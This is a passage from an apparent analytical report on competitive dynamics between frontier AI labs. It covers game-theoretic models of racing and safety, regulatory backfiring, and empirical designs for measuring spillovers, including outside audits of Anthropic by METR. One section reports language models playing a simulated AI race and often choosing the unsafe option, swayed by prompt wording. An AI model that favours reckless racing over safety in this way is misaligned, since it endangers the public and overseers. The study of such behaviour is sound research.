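| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
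| Hazard that falls on the other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | k(N − 1)p | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + k(N − 1)p | 8.3 |

Under a common rule the hurdle is just r, or 0.25 per cent, because the labs arrive together, so none gains an advantage, and together they bear all the hazard. A racing lab demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the industry would if the labs acted together.

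| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A government is unlikely to make an industry stop nearly all capability research for years, so the row with a 12-month limit may be the more useful benchmark. In that row, risk still falls by 28 percentage points.

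If speed stops affecting who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 points, which closes most of the 69-point gap between racing and a common rule. But if labs first count all the hazard from their own research, risk falls to 33 per cent, and ending the contest for the prize then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates puts three times as much weight on every private benefit of speed, including its chance at the prize. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, ending the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it comes first and 20 per cent if it comes second.

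Adding labs also raises the risk in Gan's model. Two labs would put 11 per cent of compute into research, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with an 81 per cent chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation raises risk, but they divide a fixed stock of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new lab its own compute. Gan's baseline also assumes that new labs don't change the industry's overall hazard if the research share stays the same. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may do less research as competitors enter, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

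### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan next holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The last two columns compare the results with those of a rule that binds all three.

| Restrained lab's research | Rivals' research | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
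| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan's formula implies that risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent if the rivals had stayed at 50. The partial-equilibrium effect is a fall of 14 points and the ecosystem effect is a fall of 18, which gives a leakage rate of roughly −30 per cent. Even with this favourable response, the lab reduces risk by only 27 per cent as much as the common rule would, because the other two labs create most of the danger.

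A lab's restraint can make its rivals speed up or slow down. It raises their chances of winning, which has two opposite effects. A rival with a somewhat better chance gains more from a further month's head start, because a head start changes the odds most in an even contest. But the rival also has more to lose, so the same gain is a smaller proportion of its payoff. When labs start nearly level, rivals slow down if M/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller.

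With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows. With four, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each surviving lab keeps, and with five, more than fifteen times. In the three-lab baseline, M/B is 3, which is exactly the threshold, so rivals ignore a very small restraint. They slow after a large one because each then has nearly an even chance of the prize and a lot to lose. A trial with modest restraint might therefore be a poor guide to how rivals would respond to a drastic one.

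So a race does not always make caution a strategic complement. An evaluator needs to know how much of a lab's future value depends on finishing first. If several labs could earn good profits as followers, B is large and one lab's caution may lead the others to speed up. If the leader takes nearly everything, its rivals are more likely to slow down. The fear that one lab's caution will speed up its competitors therefore fits a crowded market with a modest prize better than a winner-take-all race between two labs.

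### Better safety research can speed up the race

A safety measure can also change how the labs that adopt it behave. Suppose safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive at every lab, perhaps because one lab publishes a better method. If the labs didn't change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent, a drop of 9 points instead of 12.

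| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their 50% research share | Research share they choose | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% (the ceiling) | 44% |

The labs speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for an extra month of delay to remove, while the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 per cent. Delay no longer clears that hurdle at a research share of 50 per cent, so the labs speed up until it does. Across the improvements in the table, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. The safety research is still clearly worth having, but an evaluation that assumed the old speed would overstate its benefit by about a third or more.

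The same thing happens if labs put more compute into safety. Requiring every lab to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers risk from 75 to 54 per cent. But the labs also raise capability research to 75 per cent of compute, leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the risk would be 4 per cent.

### Openness and the White House Accord

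Gan finds one arrangement in which labs slow to the pace of a common rule without anyone setting their research shares. Every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research moves everyone's frontier, so the hazard it adds grows in step with the months it saves. The lab then compares the whole hazard with its own discounting, and the hurdle falls from 8.3 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

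Real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until then, and one that keeps some research private can still use it to pull ahead. Publishing a model's weights also reveals much less than publishing everything the lab learned while making it. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. Gan's result therefore shows that openness can slow the race to the extent that it removes leads, but not that open-weight models do so. A release that helps laggards catch up while the leader keeps its best work private may not slow the race.

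Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement by AI and chip companies on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast labs develop, so each faces the same hurdle and still puts half its compute into research. Audits might lower risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but the labs would offset part of that reduction by developing faster. Even if audits raised safety's share of compute to 25 per cent, the risk would still be 54 per cent.

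A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't hold in this model either. A racing lab will delay another month only if doing so removes at least 8.3 per cent of the hazard. At the common rule's pace, another month removes only 0.25 per cent, so every signatory would want to speed up again. If only one lab kept the promise, the risk would be 57 per cent.

I think the conclusion about audits is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff, so it cannot slow down only if others do, or speed up after catching a rival cheating. An accord that helped labs observe one another therefore could not change their speed in the model, even if it would in reality.

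### What labs can see of one another

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for such reactions. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate that is slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

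In one of their examples, the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development. A unit of progress adds 2 to the logarithm of a firm's own profit and subtracts 1 from its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, they gain half a unit of capability per period, worth 0.5 to each. But a firm that keeps to the threshold while its rival races gives up half a unit of its own progress, worth 1. These two figures, 0.5 and 1, divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges:

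| Effective hazard per period | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing (keeping to the safety threshold) |
| Above 1 | Pacing remains stable, but unconditional racing does not |

The middle range matters most to an evaluator, because there the same restraint can succeed or fail depending on what firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that can slow down until its rival catches up, with the hazard at 0.9 and the technology and prize held fixed. If the rival then joins it in pacing, development stays safe permanently. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races at once, because its payoff from doing so is 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 from slowing down temporarily.

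Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because the models differ in what a firm can accomplish by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can keep the frontier at a safe level, and a follower that catches up can choose to stay there too. In Tan's, players expect that someone will deploy anyway. Evidence that safety research can catch up during a pause would therefore support Fudenberg and Koh's prediction.

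Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. If a firm secretly races for six months while the threshold rises at half the firm's speed, it builds a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. The threat of a race afterwards may not deter it. Pacing fails at any lag when danger is low enough and survives at any lag when danger is high enough. In the intermediate case, and with a limit on how dangerous development can get, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a cutoff.

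Measures that reveal a lab's internal progress, such as admitting outside evaluators like the research organisation METR, are useful even if the evaluators find nothing wrong. They shorten the time in which a lab could race unseen, which makes it safer for rivals to hold back. An assessment limited to the lab's own systems would miss that benefit.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race riskier. But teams in their model choose once and cannot react, so knowing that a rival is close only tells a team how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reward restraint and respond to cheating, so information helps them cooperate. Frontier labs do react to one another over time, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's account. But there are more than two frontier labs, and a lab may not be able to tell whether a rival's sudden advance came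 from cheating or from a good idea.

Firms may also watch each other to learn whether a technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to deploy now or test privately and deploy later. Releasing early gives a firm a larger market share, but it also shows everyone whether the technology is dangerous, which helps the rival because the firms' risks are correlated. If private tests are accurate, the advantage of going first can push both firms to release too early. If the tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let its rival experiment on the public, and too few release early even for the firms' joint profits. One firm's delay can then make the other more willing to deploy, because it can no longer learn from its rival's release.

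### When a rule for customers makes the lab relax

Companies other than rivals also respond. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, but each additional improvement costs more than the last.

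In one example, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. A regulator then requires specialists to bring the product to at least 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will do all the work needed to comply. The developer's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product's safety drops slightly, to 0.49.

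The same formulas imply a larger loss with a floor of 0.38, which would lower final safety to 0.38, about a quarter below the unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, provided that each gets a share. Much weaker floors have no effect, and floors above 0.5 cannot reduce safety.

Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.25 under equal sharing. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so without a rule to enforce it.

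The backfiring result holds only if the specialist can replace the developer's safety work. That assumption is reasonable for checking a medical chatbot's accuracy, but a hospital's software supplier probably can't correct a deceptive tendency in the underlying AI. The model behind this result also treats safety as a single number, so work on one danger can offset neglect of another. An evaluator should therefore ask which safety tasks a customer could take over, because a weak rule on customers may lead the lab to do less of those tasks.

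### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models differ on the direction of rivals' response mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the prize, the danger and what companies can observe.

| Assumption | Predicted response | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A firm can credibly commit to caution, and speed competes with safety for resources | Rivals slow down | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
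| The prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps: M/B above N(N − 2) | Rivals slow when one lab does | Gan |
| The prize is smaller: M/B below N(N − 2) | Rivals speed up when one lab slows slightly | Gan |
| Every capability finding reaches every lab immediately | Labs slow to the common rule's pace | Gan |
| Danger is intermediate and firms can see and answer each other's moves | Firms race or pace, depending on what they expect | Fudenberg and Koh |
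| Danger is intermediate and progress stays hidden beyond the cutoff | Pacing breaks down | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Catastrophe costs both players the same, whoever deploys | A worse catastrophe deters nobody | Tan |
| A rival's release teaches more than private tests | Firms wait for others to go first | Choi and colleagues |
| Customers can replace the developer's safety work | A weak rule on customers makes the developer relax | Laufer and colleagues |

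None of these models bases its predicted response on the observed behaviour of AI labs, not even Gan's, which gives precise percentages. Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chooses the contest sensitivity that produces this share. The contest's 7.5 per cent contribution is what remains of the hurdle after subtracting the other parts, so it is not evidence that real labs care that much about winning.

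Some of the results depend heavily on these inputs. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and contest sensitivity stays the same, racing labs put only 8 per cent of compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, a research share of 50 per cent is not stable at any contest sensitivity.

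Gan also fixes each lab's safety effort. If labs in the model could choose it, they would move compute from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing. Real labs need that revenue, so we cannot use the model to estimate how much competition would reduce safety work. We also cannot use it to estimate displacement or price effects, because no customer changes supplier. The leakage rate of −30 per cent reflects only the rivals' choice of research speed, and it could rise above zero if users left the restrained lab for a less careful one.

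Finally, the labs in Gan's model all have the same compute, technology and prospects, so the calibration gives the same result whichever lab pauses. In practice, a pause by the leader would probably affect its rivals differently from a pause by a lab several months behind.

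## Choose an empirical design for a handful of labs

Economists' models differ on whether rivals slow down or speed up when one lab becomes more cautious, so an evaluator needs evidence of what real labs do. The simplest method is to compare a lab that adopted a safety measure with labs that did not, but those labs' responses to the measure distort the comparison.

Suppose labs A and B both start with a risk index of 10, and A adopts a practice that lowers its own index to 8. B's index could then change in several ways:

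| Response at lab B | A | B | Apparent effect (A's change minus B's) | Ecosystem effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| B takes in the users whom A turns away | 8 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| B copies the practice | 8 | 8 | 0 | −4 |

Displacement doubles the apparent effect, from −2 to −4, although total risk has not changed. If B copies A, the apparent effect is zero although total risk has fallen by 4. The comparison ranks the three cases in reverse order, and more data on A and B would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The evaluator needs either a comparison group that the measure cannot affect or an outcome that covers all the labs.

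### Randomise the share of people treated

A French experiment shows how to measure displacement directly. The government paid private agencies to help unemployed graduates find work, but a graduate who received this help might take a job that another would have got. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, therefore randomised in two stages, a design called *randomised saturation*. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get the offer.

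After eight months, graduates offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same markets who were not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets where nobody received help. Compared with graduates in those markets, graduates offered help were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, so most of the 2.5-point gap came from worse outcomes for those not offered help.

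J-PAL, the economists' research network, adds that the loss reached 7.7 points in extremely competitive job markets, and that the gain among people offered help had disappeared after twelve months. Only 35 per cent of those offered help had enrolled, so many people in the treated group were losing jobs to others in the same group.

This design needs a lot of data. The study covered nearly 30,000 job seekers, yet the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Crépon and colleagues could not detect any growth in displacement as the treated share rose, though theory predicts it. They also had no data on ineligible workers, who may have lost jobs too.

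An AI lab could run a similar trial of a new refusal rule by applying it to different shares of accounts in different countries. The lab could randomise the order in which countries get the rule, so that none is permanently left without a useful safeguard. It would also need to measure harm using data from outside its own systems, such as police reports of online fraud. With 30 countries instead of 235 labour markets, the trial could probably detect only large displacement.

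The trial would identify how users respond, provided that treating accounts in one country does not affect other countries. That assumption could fail because fraudsters often target foreigners. A change in harm in the untreated countries when the trial began would be a warning sign. Rivals' responses are harder to measure this way, because a company with a single worldwide safety policy would change it in treated and untreated countries alike, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

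### Compare places by their exposure to one company

A company's decision sometimes affects some places more than others, which allows a comparison without an experiment. The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all its shops in September 2014, but its market share varied from state to state. CVS's own researchers compared states where it had at least 15 per cent of the retail pharmacy market with states where it had no shops. They reported in 2015 that cigarette sales had fallen by 1 per cent in the first group relative to the second over eight months. CVS had an obvious interest in the result, but its researchers chose the right outcome to measure. They included sales by other retailers, so a smoker who switched to buying cigarettes at a petrol station did not count as a success.

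This is a *difference-in-differences* design with measured exposure, which compares the change over time in places that depended heavily on one lab with the change in places that did not. Suppose lab A adopts a rule that cuts the scams people run with its model by 20 per cent. Before the rule, A's model accounted for 40 per cent of AI-assisted scams in one group of countries and 10 per cent in another. After it, AI-assisted scams fall by 6 per cent in the first group and 3 per cent in the second.

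A 30-point difference in exposure therefore corresponds to a 3-point difference in the fall in scams, or 0.1 points for each point of exposure. Without displacement it would be 0.2 points, because the rule removes a fifth of A's scams. So half of those scams have moved to other models, which is a leakage rate of 50 per cent.

Both groups also share a fall of 2 per cent that exposure does not explain. The evaluator would normally attribute this fall to other causes, such as better spam filters, so the estimate would leave out any part of it that came from rivals copying A's rule worldwide. Economists call this the *missing intercept* problem, and it is why a comparison between towns could not show what a national tuition subsidy does to wages.

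Several divisions of the AI market could play the part of CVS's states:

| Division | Why exposure might differ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Labs do not all sell in the same countries or serve every language equally well | Attackers and victims may live in different countries |
| Customer industries | Law firms and game studios may prefer different models | Industries adopt AI at different speeds |
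| Programming tasks | Developers pick models by language or type of work | They can switch in minutes, so old shares soon mean little |
| Cloud platforms | Companies tend to buy the models their provider already offers | Platforms that carry many labs' models offer little contrast |

The evaluator needs a count of harm that includes every lab's models, and A's share in each region from before the measure, because the measure affects later shares. The design assumes that, without the measure, high- and low-exposure regions would have followed the same trend. That assumption is probably wrong if the regions were already diverging in the months before the measure. It is also doubtful if the measure appears to have reduced something it could not affect, such as card skimming at cash machines.

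### Look for a break at a known date

An *event study* tracks an outcome before and after the date of a measure and attributes any sudden change at that date to the measure. Economists often track share prices this way. To see whether rivals respond to a lab's new safeguard, an evaluator could send the same harmful test requests to the rivals' models every week and record how many each model refuses. The method needs frequent observations and an exact date. It can identify a quick response if nobody expected the event and nothing else that could affect the outcome happened at the same time.

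Frontier labs make both conditions hard to meet. They brief customers and outside testers before a launch, and news leaks, so a rival may react weeks before the official date. An evaluator who compares the month before with the month after will then count some of the rival's response in the baseline. A break before the announcement is a sign of such anticipation, and the evaluator can start the window at the first credible report instead.

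Common shocks are a greater danger. For example, several AI companies signed the White House Accord together. If two of them tightened their testing in autumn 2026, one may have imitated the other, or both may have been carrying out the accord. Studying a competing lab that did not sign helps somewhat, because it could follow their example but had made no such promise. However, it may have expected the government to approach it next.

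The growth rate of a total across labs can also change without any event to cause it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An evaluator who saw only the total could easily attribute the change to a measure that coincided with it, so it is safer to plot each lab separately.

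### Build a comparison lab from several others

If no single lab resembles the one that adopted the measure, a weighted average of other labs, called a *synthetic control*, might. Suppose lab A's risk index was 8, 9 and 10 in the three quarters before it adopted the measure, while B's was 6, 7 and 8 and C's was 10, 11 and 12. An average that gives B and C equal weight matches A's index in all three quarters. In the next quarter, A's index is 9, B's is 10 and C's is 14. The average of B and C is now 12, so the measure appears to have lowered A's index by 3 points.

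The method identifies the effect on A only if the practice does not affect B and C. If displaced users added 1 to both B's and C's indices, the synthetic A should have been 11 and the true effect on A was −2. The total effect was zero, because B and C together gained the 2 points A lost. The labs that track A best are usually its closest competitors, and A's users are most likely to move to those labs. A company in a different business avoids that problem but is probably a poor match.

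The leading lab is especially hard to match, because no weighted average of lower capability scores can equal the highest one. An evaluator could match growth rates instead, but this assumes that leaders and followers improve in the same way. The design needs a long run of comparable data on every lab. Its estimate is less reliable if the match is poor before the measure begins, or if the estimate changes a lot when the evaluator leaves out one comparison lab.

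To check whether an estimated effect could be due to chance, the evaluator can use a *permutation test*, which repeats the calculation as though each of the other labs had adopted the practice instead. If A shows the largest gap among five labs, the p-value is 0.20, because chance alone would put it first one time in five. With one adopter among ten labs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so even a very large effect cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With two adopters among ten, there are 45 possible pairs, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.022.

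These p-values assume that every lab was equally likely to adopt the practice, but careful labs are more likely to adopt it. A small p-value is also evidence only against the claim that the practice had no effect at any lab. The gap might come from an improvement at lab A or from harm displaced to the other labs, and the test cannot separate the two.

### Simulate a rule that nobody has tried

An evaluator can use a *structural model* to predict the effect of a common rule that has never existed, which comparisons of past data cannot directly measure. The evaluator estimates how customers choose between AI models and how labs set prices and safeguards, then calculates what customers and labs would do under the new rule. This requires data on prices and sales, and some past changes in supply that were unrelated to demand. The prediction also depends on the assumed behaviour, so it will include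 no imitation between labs if the structural model doesn't allow for it.

Economists have begun to estimate customer demand for AI models, and these estimates could replace some of the assumptions in a model such as Gan's.

An evaluator also has to decide which companies compete with which. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races between players who compete only with their neighbours in a network. When every player had the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone competed with everyone. When a few players had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became less common in almost all the settings tested. A model that treats all labs as equal competitors could therefore exaggerate the danger of a race.

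One good way to test the model is to hold back a past event. For example, the evaluator could fit the model to data from before November 2026 and use it to predict how customers and rivals responded to the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the prediction is badly wrong, a forecast about a pause deserves little trust, however well the model fits the data used to build it.

### Let people play the part of labs

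Researchers cannot randomise competition between real labs, but they can study it in a game with randomised rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they were level.

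A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. At the 90 per cent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

The game's payoffs give players a strong reason to respond to the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, but 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

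Yet Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in Unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 per cent games, and players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their behaviour. They had preregistered hypotheses about both effects.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation, which means caution was a strategic complement in the terms of the economic models. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

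Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this result was only just significant and depended on which variables the analysis included. Both findings came from exploratory analysis. The opponent's last move was partly a reaction to the player's own earlier moves, so these associations may not be causal.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in August. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People and models differed more in how much their play varied than in their averages. Individual people ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, whereas each model kept to a fairly narrow band. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common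 patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Describing the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate check of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A simulation that casts language models as frontier labs may therefore measure the effect of the prompt more than the effect of competition. Such simulations are cheap to run, so they are useful for finding confusing instructions before a study with people.

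A game with human players can identify the effect of whatever the researcher randomises, among those players and under those rules. It could show whether people cooperate more when they can see each other's progress or make binding promises, but not how large the effect would be at a company with investors, lawyers and a board. In this game a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI lab would also hurt its rivals and the public. Every participant also had a competitor, so the experiment did not test whether competition itself makes people less careful. An experimenter could test this by having some participants play alone.

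### Commit to predictions and report a range

An evaluator should fix the indicators in advance, as well as the definition of the effect. If someone checks 20 unrelated indicators at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. It is safer to publish a short list before the measure takes effect, along with what each explanation predicts. For a lab that tightens its refusals, the list might look like this:

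| Indicator | If users move to rivals | If rivals copy the lab | If a common shock moves them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' refusals of fixed test requests | No change | Rise after the lab's | Rise at about the same time |
| Rivals' traffic from the users affected | Rises | Rises less, or falls | No clear pattern |
| Refusals at labs in unrelated markets | No change | Little change | Rise as well |

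Secrecy still prevents anyone outside the labs from following a user from one company to another. The evaluator can instead report *bounds*, the lowest and highest estimates consistent with what is known. Suppose a lab turns away 1,000 people with harmful requests, and investigators trace 300 of them and find that 180 went to a rival and 120 gave up. The share of all 1,000 who went to a rival is then between 18 per cent, if all the untraced people gave up, and 88 per cent, if they all went to a rival.

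The harm each person does may also change when they move to the rival's model. If they become anywhere from half to one and a half times as harmful as before, the leakage rate lies between 9 and 132 per cent, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the measure lowered or raised total harm. The evaluator can still use this calculation to identify the most valuable thing to find out next. Tracing another 400 people, for example, would more than halve the range for the share that moved.

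### What outsiders can measure

In 2026 an evaluator could use several kinds of public or commercial data. An *API*, or application programming interface, lets developers' software use a model, and a *system card* is the document in which a lab describes a new model's tests and safeguards.

| Data | Possible use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| API prices | Rivals' price response | Negotiated discounts |
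| Usage shares | Movement of customers | Most chatbot conversations and use of downloaded models |
| Release dates | Whether rivals speed up or delay | When training began and ended |
| System cards | Changes in testing and safeguards | Tests the lab chose not to publish |
| Job records | Researchers changing employer | What they work on and what they know |
| Chip rental prices | Slack or shortage of compute | Long contracts and chips that labs own |

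System cards contain some outside checks, but these can rely heavily on the lab. METR's summary in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card was based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of earlier models (METR, 2026). METR also had ten working days to run a small number of its own tests. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the text.

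Unreleased models are a more serious gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. The data show a sustained acceleration when the company's internal models are included. An evaluator who used only release dates and public scores could miss a lab speeding up in response to a rival.

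### What only the labs hold

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a frontier lab's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

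METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

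Such a large change from other causes can hide the effect of a safety measure. Suppose a lab had adopted a practice in October 2025 that slowed its research by 20 per cent, just as other causes doubled its speed. Its research would run at 1.6 times the old rate, and a before-and-after comparison would make the practice appear to have sped up the research. Comparing the lab with others would correct for this only if AI had sped up their research by the same amount. METR's estimate for models from all developers was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic accelerated more than the others or that the benchmarks measure its models differently.

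Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern about spillovers, because publishing the evidence needed to evaluate a race might speed it up. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which would help an evaluator predict how fast a rival could respond to a pause.

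Access to the private material also matters for judging a lab's own safety reports. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) read a private version of the report. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

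The risk that Gan's model predicts depends heavily on safety's share of compute, but outsiders have no verified figure for it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic has since offered to disclose more. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the labs allocate compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures and a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations continuing access to internal data. One snapshot from one lab can't show how competitors respond to a safety measure. To estimate spillovers, evaluators would need the same measurements from Anthropic's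 competitors at regular intervals, starting before the next major safety measure takes effect.

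## Measure whether rivals copy or undercut a safety practice

Outsiders can see the safety policies that labs publish, the laws that draw on them and the promises that labs make to governments, but they can't yet see comparable data on how each lab does its safety work. The public records can show who adopted what and when. They are weaker evidence that one lab influenced another, because the same governments press all the labs, and even weaker evidence that any lab changed its conduct.

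One lab's practice can reach another through several channels, and each has an innocent explanation that an evaluator should rule out:

| Channel | How it works | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A rival reads a lab's policy and adopts something similar | Both labs are responding to the same danger |
| Reputation | Customers and staff prefer the careful lab, so rivals match it | The careful lab also has the better model |
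| Law | Legislators make the practice compulsory for every lab | The law was coming anyway |
| Published methods | Rivals use a technique that the lab has made public | Rivals invented it independently |
| Relative-risk clauses | A lab lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker | The lab wanted to cut costs anyway |

A *relative-risk clause* in a lab's safety policy lets the lab lower its safeguards if rivals have weaker ones. Weak safeguards can then spread from lab to lab, just as stronger ones do when labs imitate each other.

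### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders say they want to start a "race to the top". They argue that if a lab can be careful and still sell one of the best models, nobody can claim that safety is unaffordable. Customers would begin to expect the same care from competitors, who would have to provide it. So Anthropic wants its approach to managing risk to be "exportable". Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety may earn a lab a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits, and more influence over future regulation.

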